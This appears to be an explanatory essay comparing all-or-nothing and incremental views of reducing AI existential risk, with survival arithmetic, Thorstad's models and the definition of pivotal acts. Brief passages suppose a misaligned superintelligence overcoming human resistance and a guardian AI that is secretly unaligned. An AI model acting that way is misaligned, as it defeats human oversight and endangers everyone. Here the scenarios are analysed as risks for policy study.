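# All-or-nothing and incremental views of progress on AI existential risk

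## Two ways of counting progress against AI catastrophe

Artificial intelligence may one day cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who take this possibility seriously disagree about what counts as progress against it. People with the all-or-nothing view count a step as progress only if it decisively ends the danger, while people with the incremental view think that many partial reductions in risk are each worth having and add up. The two groups can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same law or research project.

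One example is California's law SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. It requires large developers of the most advanced AI to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents, and it gives legal protection to employees who blow the whistle (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). None of these provisions stops a company from building a system.

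One early summary, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, calls the law "a pretty great step", though its author hopes that later laws will build on it. The forum post *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?*, which also covers a similar law in New York, starts from the view that neither law will do much on its own and raises the possibility that both are essentially symbolic. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) concludes that SB 53 is not enough. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

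Two people can agree on all the facts about SB 53 and still read Newsom's remark differently. An incrementalist will emphasize "a little", because even a small reduction in risk is progress. Someone who holds the all-or-nothing view will stress "not enough", and can add that a company could obey every line of the law and still build a system that kills everyone.

(The law's own term "catastrophic risk" covers much smaller events than extinction. It starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A law can therefore do well by its own definition and still leave the existential danger where it was.)

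### What the danger is and why it recurs

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train modern systems on data and reward rather than writing out their goals line by line, so what a system ends up pursuing may differ from what they wanted. In a weak system, such a mistake is a nuisance that people can fix. The worry is that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking, could pursue the wrong goals, overcome human resistance, and leave nobody able to correct the error.

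The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on the problem since 2000, says in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the field does not know how to ensure that advanced systems have goals compatible with human survival. MIRI expects this question to arise because, according to another of its texts, *The Problem*, progress in AI has no natural stopping point at the human level.

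The danger recurs because several companies in several countries build advanced systems and keep replacing them with more capable ones. A method that kept one generation safe may fail on the next, and a careful company cannot protect the world from a careless competitor. Suppose that five developers each build one new system a year, and that each system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, for the first year's five systems, and about 39% for the fifty systems built over ten years. Real failures would not be independent, because companies copy one another's methods, so the actual figures would differ, but there would still be many chances for a catastrophe.

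Some of the danger may also come from existing systems, which someone could steal or misuse at any time. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model both risk that depends on the level of technology and "transition" risk that depends on how fast technology advances. Halting new development would remove the transition risk, but the other risk would continue for as long as the world stayed at the same level of technology.

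### Probability, odds, hazard rate and cumulative risk

Much of the dispute turns on four quantities that people easily confuse.

The familiar way to count progress is by the probability of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has said that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments. *The Problem* quotes this remark and another from April 2024, in which Hinton put the risk above 50%. Numbers like these are rough judgements, and the arithmetic below does not make them more reliable.

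The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 10% probability of catastrophe gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9, so the odds of survival are 9 to 1. At 50%, the odds are even. Odds are most useful near 0% and 100%, where large changes in a situation barely move the percentage, so some people prefer to count progress by the logarithm of the odds.

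The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. At a hazard rate of 2% a year, 20 out of 1,000 worlds like this one would be expected to suffer a catastrophe in the first year. In the second year the 2% applies only to the 980 that remain, so the expected loss is 19.6. The expected number of losses shrinks each year while the hazard rate stays the same. For comparison, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the existential hazard rate from natural disasters is below one in 870,000 a year.

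Cumulative risk is the total chance of catastrophe over a period of time. If the hazard rate is h in every year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for n years is (1 − h)ⁿ, and the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. At 2% a year, the cumulative risk is about 18% over ten years and 64% over fifty. Adding up the yearly figures would give 20% and 100%, which is too high because the catastrophe can happen only once. Hinton's 10% is also a cumulative risk. Spread evenly over 20 years, it corresponds to a hazard rate of about half a percent a year.

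Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "cumulative risk" differently, to mean the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time. If that area is x, the chance of survival is e⁻ˣ. An area of 1, such as 2% a year for fifty years, therefore gives about a 37% chance of survival and a 63% chance of catastrophe. The 64% above is slightly higher because it compounds the risk yearly rather than continuously.

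### Three claims inside the all-or-nothing view

"All or nothing" can mean that the outcome is binary, that effort helps only above some threshold, or that only a permanent end to the danger counts as progress. People often assert all three together, but they are separate claims and each needs its own support.

The binary claim is that humanity either suffers an existential catastrophe or does not. This is plainly true of extinction, and Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, concludes that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. The claim is less clear-cut for a "drastic loss of prospects", since someone has to decide how large a loss counts as drastic. A stronger version holds that futures with a catastrophe are all about equally bad and futures without one are all about equally good. Forethought's *Against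 Maxipok*, a summary of a paper by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, calls roughly this version "Dichotomy" and rejects it. One of its examples is a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but would also lock in authoritarian rule and make the future 5% less valuable. The chance of survival is 100% with the world government and 99% without it. But if a free future is worth 100 points, the expected value is 95 points with the world government and 99 without it. The binary claim can therefore be true of survival even though the value of the future comes in degrees.

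The threshold claim is that work on safety achieves nothing below a certain level of effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for stopping the development of superintelligence, can sound as if they hold this claim. But in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the book's website, they answer no. They think an AI would not have to be perfectly aligned for things to go very well, although a partly or even mostly aligned one would probably still bring catastrophe. This is a claim about how well aligned an AI must be. The threshold claim requires a much bolder assumption, that work which falls short of that standard does not improve anybody's chance of ever meeting it. Such work could still help if later work builds on it, just as a rope too short to reach a man in a well becomes useful when a second is tied to it.

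The permanence claim is that only a lasting end to the danger counts as progress. If so, neither a treaty that delays superintelligence by five years nor a rule that halves the hazard rate achieves anything unless something else later removes the danger. The claim has a mathematical source in Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who show that a catastrophe must come sooner or later unless the hazard rate eventually falls toward zero. Whether this makes a temporary reduction worthless depends on what can happen in the time gained.

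The history of the space shuttle shows how one can accept the binary claim and reject the other two. In January 1986, cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in one of *Challenger*'s boosters. Hot gas escaped, and all seven of the crew died. The outcome was binary, because the crew would either survive the launch or die. But the chance of failure could vary. It was higher in the cold, so waiting for a warmer day would have lowered it, and a better joint would have lowered it further. The engineers did not need to reach a threshold of effort to make the launch safer. NASA later redesigned the joint and flew again. The redesign was worth making even though a different fault destroyed *Columbia* in 2003 and killed another seven people.

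The same holds for AI if a measure cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 18%. Humanity still either survives or does not, but out of every 100 worlds in that position, on average two more would survive.

People can also hold other combinations of these claims. A donor might believe that nothing short of a worldwide ban is enough, and give money to a campaign that raises the chance of such a ban from 5% to 6%. This donor accepts the permanence claim but still works in small steps, each of which makes the ban more likely. Dismissing the donation requires either the threshold claim or a reason to doubt that the campaign raises the chance by one percentage point.

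### What the incremental view says and assumes

The incremental view, in the form that people dispute, has two parts. The first is that a measure that lowers the chance of catastrophe has value in proportion to the reduction, even if most of the danger remains. The second is that several such measures together achieve more than any one of them alone, enough to justify the money and political effort they require. Nobody would dispute the weaker claim that a smaller risk is better than a larger one if the reduction is free.

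The reductions "add up" only in a loose sense, because they multiply. If the risk is 20% and each of three measures removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the risk falls to 18%, then 16.2%, then about 14.6%. Each reduction is slightly smaller in percentage points than the one before. Someone who holds the incremental view can admit this, and also that a 14.6% risk is still terrible.

The view requires each measure to change what developers do. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify that they comply. If a company publishes its plan and then carries on exactly as before, the measure does not reduce the risk. The measures also need to fail for different reasons. If all three in the example rely on developers reporting honestly, a single dishonest developer defeats all three at once, and the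 14.6% figure no longer holds.

For a weak law to count as progress, it must also not use up the political will to pass a strong one, or must at least do more good than that loss does harm. A measure that only provides more time helps only if someone uses that time. These conditions may hold for some measures and not others, so a person can be an incrementalist about security at AI companies and still doubt that disclosure laws do any good. The incremental view does not require that catastrophe arrive gradually or that small measures be enough in the end.

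On the decisive side, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI until development can go ahead without the risk of catastrophe. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced systems (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, states the incremental view most clearly. It argues that governments that accept that transformative AI may arrive within years should regard virtually anything that even marginally improves the odds as worth its cost, and it recommends steps such as reporting rules and protection for whistleblowers.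 A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI defends imperfect safety bills on more practical grounds, arguing that if they fail, the likely result is worse law or none.

The two camps overlap. Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, where few would expect a disclosure law to prevent an AI catastrophe. Yet MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post that gives its author's own views, welcomes a Senate bill that would make developers disclose detailed information about their systems to the Department of Energy before deployment. The post says the bill would not by itself prevent the premature development of superintelligence, but calls it "a great first step" because it could build the institutions and credibility that an international agreement would need.

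## When the danger returns every year: ending it or lowering it

The permanence claim is that only a lasting end to the danger counts as progress. Simple arithmetic supports it. If catastrophe has the same chance of happening every year, it will happen eventually, and lowering the yearly chance only postpones it. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the yearly chance stays constant and that nothing ever ends the danger, and people dispute both assumptions.

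### Survival at a constant hazard rate

Let S(t) be the probability that humanity has avoided an existential catastrophe up to year t, and h(t) the hazard rate at that time. Over a very short time dt, catastrophe destroys a fraction h(t)dt of the worlds that have survived so far. Survival therefore falls at the rate

dS/dt = −h(t) × S(t).

With S(0) = 1, the solution is

S(t) = exp(−H(t)),

where H(t) is the area under the hazard curve from now until year t. If the hazard rate is constant, this area is a rectangle of height h and width t, and survival is e⁻ʰᵗ.

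| Years from now | Survival at 5% a year | Survival at 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 78% |
| 50 | 8% | 29% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 200 | 0.005% | 0.7% |

Halving the annual risk doubles the time it takes for the chance of survival to fall to any given level, which is why 8% and 0.7% appear in both columns. Catastrophe comes after 20 years on average at 5% a year, 40 years at 2.5%, and 200 years at 0.5%. Unless the risk is cut to zero, catastrophe still comes eventually.

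A temporary measure does even less. If a law halves the 5% rate for ten years and then lapses, it multiplies the chance of survival at every later date by e^0.25, or about 1.28. The chance of surviving to year 100 rises from 0.7% to 0.9%. This is the strongest argument that only ending the danger counts.

The same arithmetic applies to real proposals. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, analyses a suggestion from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may impose at, for example, 1% a month. A single company at that cap would create an 11% chance of catastrophe in one year and a 70% chance in ten, so the cap makes sense only for a short period. The AI Futures Project expects the period to be short. It estimates that, at full speed, AI would need about 18 months to go from fully automating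 software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In that time, one company at the cap would create a 16% chance of catastrophe.

Assuming a constant annual risk may be too optimistic, because dangerous technology tends to spread. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models civilizations in which many actors each have the means to destroy the civilization. Suppose half of such civilizations would die within 600 years if the number of actors stayed fixed. If the number of actors instead grew by just 1% a year, half would die within about 190 years.

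The argument for permanence concerns the very long run, but people also care about the next fifty years. Out of 1,000 worlds, about 82 would last fifty years at a 5% hazard rate and about 287 at 2.5%. Most people alive today would call that progress, even if they knew that all 1,000 worlds would eventually be gone. People value cancer treatments in the same way, even though the patients will eventually die of something else. The permanence claim follows from the arithmetic only with the added premise that almost all value lies in the distant future.

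### Thorstad's Simple Model

The philosopher David Thorstad asks how much of that distant value a partial measure can secure. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad challenges the belief that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and the reasoning bears directly on partial measures. It starts from a "Simple Model" that the philosopher Toby Ord devised. Each century of human existence has the same value v, each century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value comes after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

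v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it secures one century plus everything that may follow, which is worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The gain is the product of the two, and the r cancels:

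f × r × v/r = f × v.

A 10% cut in this century's risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, the same cut removes more of it but protects a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating all risk for N centuries is worth only N centuries, because the risk then returns to its old level.

Thorstad also considers cutting the risk by the same fraction f in every century. This is worth (f/(1 − f)) × (v/r). With r at 20%, a 10% cut in every century is worth five-ninths of one century, a 90% cut is worth 45 centuries, and a 99% cut is worth 495. The value grows without limit as the cut approaches 100%. This illustrates the all-or-nothing view well, because nearly all the value comes from removing the last small part of the risk.

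Assuming that later centuries are more valuable than the present one adds less to the value of reducing risk than one might expect. A 10% cut in this century's 20% risk is worth half a century if value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, and 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of that number.

Partial measures still have value in the Simple Model, so the strict permanence claim, that they achieve nothing, is false even there. A tenth of a century is ten years of the whole world's existence, and a project that delivered this at a reasonable price would be one of the best ever undertaken. In the model, a partial measure is worth its benefit to people living at the time plus a modest share of the value of what comes later. Thorstad accepts that work on existential risk may be quite valuable now, and denies only that pessimism about the risk makes it astronomically valuable.

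### The time of perils

The picture changes if the present danger is temporary. Thorstad examines the "time of perils" hypothesis, an idea that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan: risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity gets through. Let the perilous period last N centuries at risk r per century, and let the risk afterwards be a much lower figure, r′. A cut of fraction f in this century's risk is then worth

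f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V(safe),

where V(safe) = v(1 − r′)/r′ is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The first term is at most f centuries, as in the Simple Model. The second can be enormous, because it counts the extra chance of reaching a long and safe future. It shrinks quickly as N grows, since a cut this century does little good if humanity must then survive forty-nine more centuries like it.

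With r at 20%, the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, in centuries, is as follows.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(One sentence in the draft of *High risk, low reward* attaches the figure of 160 to a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula and the paper's own table give 16 there.)

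A partial measure therefore has very great value only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces it on each day of a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should spend heavily on improving that chance. The second is almost certain to die whatever happens and would do better to enjoy the time left.

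The hypothesis also provides an answer to the permanence claim, even if only lasting effects matter. If the danger will end for some other reason, a measure can have a lasting effect by helping humanity survive until then.

Thorstad finds three arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive. The first is that humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has explained how this would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. The second is that humanity may settle other planets, which would protect against asteroids but much less against a hostile superintelligence, since it could presumably kill a few colonists on Mars too. The third, discussed in the next part of this section, is that economic growth might make societies spend more on safety. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most here, that AI itself might end the perilous period, because it raises too many questions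 for one paper.

In debates about AI, the main reason for expecting the danger to pass is usually that humanity may face it only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, makes this argument about superintelligence. It may kill everyone, but if people survive the transition, the risk may not persist, and a benevolent superintelligence might suppress other threats too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. A patient has such an operation once, so if better preparation makes it safer, no later operation cancels the benefit. The comparison fits badly if many companies keep building more capable systems, since each one is a new operation, and better if the first superintelligence largely determines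 what happens next.

The critique also objects that the Simple Model treats the hazard rate as known, when nobody knows it. A comment on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero* makes a similar point, using the economist Martin Weitzman's result that when the true rate is unknown, the effective rate falls over time toward the lowest plausible one. Suppose AI is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10% hazard rate every year. The hazard rate today is then 5%, but the chance of surviving fifty years is about 50%, rather than the 8% in the earlier table, because humanity survives if AI is harmless.

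This makes the future look better, but by itself it doesn't make partial measures more valuable. Halving the hazard in the dangerous worlds would raise survival at fifty years from 50% to 54% but leave it at 50% in the long run. In the Simple Model, too, uncertainty about the level of risk doesn't affect the value of a partial measure, because cutting risk by a fraction f is worth f centuries at every level. A partial measure has large long-run value only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later.

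The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that 1% confidence in this is more than enough when the stakes are so large, and Thorstad's table supports him. If there is a 1% chance that the perils last two centuries and give way to a risk of 0.01%, that possibility alone adds 1.6 centuries to the value of a 10% cut, sixteen times its value in the Simple Model. The two values are equal at a probability of 1 in 1,600. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the objection might lower the value of reducing risk by a factor of 100, but argues that the remaining value still far exceeds that of other causes.

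In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post from December 2025, Thorstad responds that people cannot just assume a probability of 1%. The strong version of the hypothesis claims that risk is 10–20% this century, will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years or more. Thorstad thinks it far from obvious that this combination of claims deserves a probability of even 1 in 100,000. One can always invent stories with huge stakes and tiny probabilities, and many of them support the opposite conclusion. Yetter-Chappell answers in the comments that such stories are much less credible than the time of perils, and that the original paper called the case for the hypothesis "inconclusive" without arguing that its probability was negligible.

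Thorstad is right that the probability needs an argument. But the claim behind the figure of 160 centuries is weaker than the one the blog post attacks, since it requires risk to fall by a factor of 2,000 rather than 10,000 or 100,000. AI powerful enough to destroy humanity might also be powerful enough to protect it, so anyone who accepts the first possibility has some reason to take the second seriously. It is hard to see how someone who believes superintelligence is near could put the chance of lasting safety below 1 in 1,600.

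Even a short-lived measure is worth more if humanity is in a time of perils. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán rebuilds the model in years instead of centuries. In one example, humanity faces a risk of 0.22% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. A measure that halves the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like today's. If the 0.22% risk continued for ever, the same measure would be worth 2.5 years.

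Muñoz Morán also tests the case where a second perilous period follows the first, as it would if humanity survived AI and later faced a comparable threat. With the report's default settings, the second period lowers the value of a measure by only about a quarter. How long the measure works matters more. Muñoz Morán doubts that many measures would keep working for more than fifty years, because politics and technology change and because somebody else might have taken the same step a little later anyway.

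### A hazard rate that falls fast enough

The time of perils ends abruptly in Thorstad's model, but a gradual decline in risk can also leave humanity with a lasting chance of survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that this requires the total area under the hazard curve to be finite. The probability of survival then levels off above zero, whereas it falls toward zero if the area is infinite.

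Suppose that the hazard rate starts at 5% a year and halves every ten years. It falls to 0.16% after fifty years and 0.005% after a hundred, but never reaches zero. The area under the curve is 0.05 × 10/ln 2, or about 0.72, so the chance of surviving for ever is e^−0.72, or 49%. If a partial measure halves the whole curve, so that it starts at 2.5%, the area falls to 0.36 and the chance of surviving for ever rises to 70%. That is a gain of 21 percentage points from a measure that doesn't end the danger.

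A measure that halves the rate in the first decade only still raises permanent survival from 49% to 58%, because half of all the danger lies in that decade. The same measure in the fifth decade adds about half a percentage point. If the hazard rate were constant, a ten-year measure would not change the chance of permanent survival, whenever it came.

*Survival Strategies* (2008) gives an example of falling risk. Each hard drive has a 50% chance of failing each year, and the owner keeps one copy of the data in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on, in separate places. If the drives fail independently and the owner replaces any that break, the data have about a 29% chance of lasting for ever. But if there is also a constant yearly chance, however small, of an event that destroys every copy at once, that chance is zero again.

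The chance of survival can also approach zero when the hazard rate falls to zero too slowly. Take a rate of 0.5/(10 + t), where t is the number of years from now. It starts at 5% and falls to 2.5% after ten years, 1.25% after thirty and 0.5% after ninety, with each halving taking twice as long as the one before. The area under this curve grows without limit, so the chance of survival keeps falling toward zero. It is 30% after 100 years, 10% after 1,000 and 3% after 10,000. Halving the rate throughout raises these chances substantially, to 55%, 32% and 18%, but the limit is still zero. For the limit to be above zero, the rate has to fall faster than roughly 1/t.

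Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that growing wealth could lower the hazard rate. In their main model, each advance in technology makes the world more dangerous, but a planner can give up some consumption to make it safer. While society is poor, it gives up nothing because it badly needs the extra goods. As it gets richer, it gains less from extra goods and has more to lose, so it spends a growing share of its potential consumption on safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after the similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution.

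Whether the decline is fast enough depends on how quickly people's benefit from extra consumption shrinks as they get richer, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially and humanity has a chance of surviving for ever. If γ is exactly 1, the rate falls like 1/t, and if γ is below 1, it levels off above zero. Catastrophe is certain in both cases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a γ of 1.5 in a simulation where the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in roughly 25 years. The chance of surviving for ever is then about 65%. They chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see, so this figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

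Their model depends on governments responding well. Thorstad objected that an earlier version, by Aschenbrenner, made consumption rather than technology the source of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the revised model avoids this problem. Thorstad also pointed out that safety benefits the whole world while each country pays for its own share, so countries will tend to provide too little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result. In their example, safety measures improve at a fixed pace and technology multiplies the danger. If technology grows slowly, the area under the hazard curve is finite, but if it grows faster than a certain rate, the area is infinite and survival is impossible.

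They also conclude that if the danger comes from the level of technology, freezing technology at a dangerous level for ever makes catastrophe certain. A permanent halt ends the danger only if technology stops at a safe level.

### The two-rate model

Safety might also arrive suddenly and unpredictably, for example through a scientific breakthrough or a political agreement. As a simple illustration, suppose that each year humanity has a chance s of reaching lasting safety and a chance h of suffering a catastrophe, and that whichever happens first determines the outcome.

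The chance that neither has happened by time t is e^−(s+h)t. The chance that safety then arrives in the next short interval dt is s × dt. Adding up these chances over all future times gives

probability of survival = s/(s + h).

The odds of survival are therefore s/h. If s is 2% a year and h is 5%, then out of every 1,000 worlds still undecided at the start of a year, about 20 become safe and 50 are lost. This 2 to 5 ratio is the same every year, so two worlds in seven survive in the end.

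| Case | s | h | Survival | Average wait until the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 5% | 29% | 14 years |
| Halve the hazard | 2% | 2.5% | 44% | 22 years |
| Double the arrival rate of safety | 4% | 5% | 44% | 11 years |
| Halve both | 1% | 2.5% | 29% | 29 years |
| Safety never arrives | 0% | 5% | 0% | 20 years |
| Safety never arrives, hazard halved | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 40 years |

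In this model, halving the hazard rate helps exactly as much as doubling the rate at which lasting safety arrives. Each doubles the odds of survival, which is one reason some people prefer to measure progress in log-odds. The hazard rate never falls on its own while the race is on, but halving it permanently raises the chance of survival by 16 percentage points. Even a law that halves the hazard rate for ten years and then lapses raises the chance of survival from 29% to 34%.

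If s is zero, however, no reduction in h saves anyone in the end. The permanence claim is then right about the long run, and partial measures can only delay the catastrophe. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether anything could bring lasting safety. If s is tiny but positive, partial measures bring small gains. With s at 0.01% a year, halving the 5% hazard raises survival from 0.2% to 0.4%. Doubling s would have the same effect, although it may be much easier to double a chance that nobody has yet worked on.

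Statisticians study models of this kind as competing risks, and some published work on existential risk comes close to the two-rate version. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs a constant background risk of extinction against steady progress in making a superintelligent system safe to deploy. Waiting makes deployment safer but exposes humanity to the background risk for longer, so the best time to deploy is when the two effects balance. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the deployment risk falls by 10% a year, the best time is when the deployment risk has fallen to about 1%. The model addresses a different question from the two-rate model, because somebody chooses when to deploy, while nobody in the race controls when safety arrives.

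The least realistic assumption in the race is that both rates are steady. A steady arrival rate means that safety is as likely to come next year as in any later year, however little anyone has done so far. A treaty or a scientific solution would more plausibly take several steps. Suppose that safety needs two steps in sequence, each arriving at 4% a year, so that the average wait is still fifty years. Humanity must survive the 5% hazard through both steps, and its chance of doing so is (4/9)², or 20%. Halving the hazard raises this to 38%. If safety is certain to arrive in exactly fifty years, the chance of survival is 8%, and halving the hazard raises it to 29%. The more predictable the date of safety, the lower the initial chance of survival and the more a partial measure adds to it.

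The two rates may also depend on each other or on a common factor. Rapid progress in AI, for example, could both bring a catastrophe sooner and supply the tools to end the danger. People may also not know whether lasting safety is possible. If s is equally likely to be 4% or 0%, its average is still 2%, but the chance of survival is only 22%. Halving the hazard raises that chance to 31%, a gain of about 9 percentage points instead of 16. Doubt about whether the danger can ever end therefore weakens the case for partial measures but does not remove it.

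These choices matter more than the precision of the numbers. Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez used three kinds of model, including a time-of-perils model and a competing-risks model, to estimate the probability that civilization suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. The estimates ran from about 1% to about 49%, and nearly all of the spread came from the choice of model. Every percentage in this section also depends on that choice, so the models can help show which assumptions favour which view, but they cannot measure the danger.

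### Measures that change how soon safety arrives

The measures considered so far lower the hazard without affecting how soon safety arrives, but real measures often affect both. Because the odds of survival are s/h, a measure that cuts the hazard by 20% improves them only if it lowers s by less than 20%. Suppose that s is 2% and h is 5%, and a law lowers h to 4%. If the law also lowers s to 1.8%, the chance of survival rises from 29% to 31%. If it lowers s to 1.5%, the chance falls to 27%, even though the hazard is lower in every year. A weak law could therefore do harm by delaying a strong one. A law that made a strong one easier to pass could do more good than its direct effect suggests. If it lowered h only to 4.5% but raised s to 2.2%, the chance of survival would be 33%.

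If a general slowdown halves the pace of everything, including safety research and diplomacy, both rates fall by half. The chance of survival stays at 29%, and the average wait doubles from 14 years to 29. People alive today may value the extra years very highly, but the delay does not improve humanity's final chances. A slowdown improves those chances only if it slows dangerous development more than it slows the work that makes AI safe.

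A temporary slowdown could do this in Gan's models of AI development, where safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later system. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. In the baseline scenario, development runs at full speed and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, which corresponds to an area of 1.39 under the hazard curve. An extra year of safety research before development went ahead would reduce the area to about 0.5 and the chance of catastrophe to about 39%, ignoring any danger during that year.

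That danger is not zero, because existing systems remain in use during a pause. By Gan's test, a pause still lowers the overall chance of catastrophe if the monthly rate at which safety research reduces hazard, multiplied by the total hazard still ahead, is greater than the current monthly hazard. At the start of the scenario, safety research reduces hazard at a rate of about 8.6% a month and the total hazard ahead is 1.39, so a pause lowers that chance as long as existing systems carry a hazard below about 12% a month.

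Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The headline results also cover only the danger during rapid development, not whether the world is safe afterwards. If safety research achieved nothing, a pause would only add months of exposure to existing systems.

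## What would count as a decisive end

A decisive end to the danger is a change after which the hazard rate stays at or near zero. In the two-rate model this change arrives at rate s, and the formula is the same whether the change is a treaty, a discovery or a machine. The difference matters in practice because some measures that sound permanent would not last, and some that would end the danger could do terrible harm.

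### Three hard cases

The table gives the chance of permanent survival in the two-rate model for three cases: a treaty that stops all dangerous development for ten years, a permanent ban that has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, and a guardian AI, believed to be aligned, that prevents anyone from building an unaligned one. Suppose the treaty and the ban remove the hazard completely while they last, and that it then returns to 5% a year. Suppose the guardian AI has a 10% chance of being secretly unaligned and causing a catastrophe at once, and that otherwise it keeps the world safe for good.

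| Measure | If safety can also arrive some other way, at 2% a year | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 0% |
| Ten-year treaty | 42% | 0% |
| Ban with a 1% yearly chance of collapse | 76% | 0% |
| Guardian AI | 90% | 90% |

The last column shows which measures are decisive. Neither the treaty nor the ban is, because humanity cannot survive permanently under either unless something else ends the danger. Both are still worth a lot if something else might end it. The treaty provides ten years free of catastrophe, with an 18% chance that lasting safety arrives in that time. The ban lasts a hundred years on average, with a two-in-three chance that lasting safety arrives before it collapses.

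The treaty's value also depends on the hazard rate after it ends. If companies kept improving chips and algorithms during the ten years, and the rate afterwards was nearly 14% a year instead of 5%, the treaty would bring no gain.

The ban is formally permanent, but it has a 63% chance of collapsing within a century. For a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly chance of collapse would have to be about 0.01% and stay that low even as computing became cheaper. Bostrom warns that a pause might last only until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, after which nobody could enforce it.

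The guardian is a decisive end even though it has a 10% chance of destroying humanity. It would still be decisive with an 80% chance of being unaligned, but switching it on would then lower the chance of survival from 29% to 20% if safety could have come some other way. An aligned guardian must also stay aligned and ahead of every rival for as long as anyone could build a dangerous system, and its owners must not use it to rule everyone else. A permanent tyranny might end the danger from unaligned AI, but it would itself be an existential catastrophe. The hazard rate in the definition therefore has to include any catastrophe the measure might cause.

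### Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act

Yudkowsky calls the kind of step that could save the world a "pivotal act". *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a forum post about misuse of the term, quotes the original definition as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Researchers now use the term for events that settle the outcome in humanity's favour or drastically raise the chance of a good one.

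Yudkowsky explains the idea with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome, a black ace is a fatal one, and dealing continues until an ace appears. A card that changed the aces in the deck from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the game would continue. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

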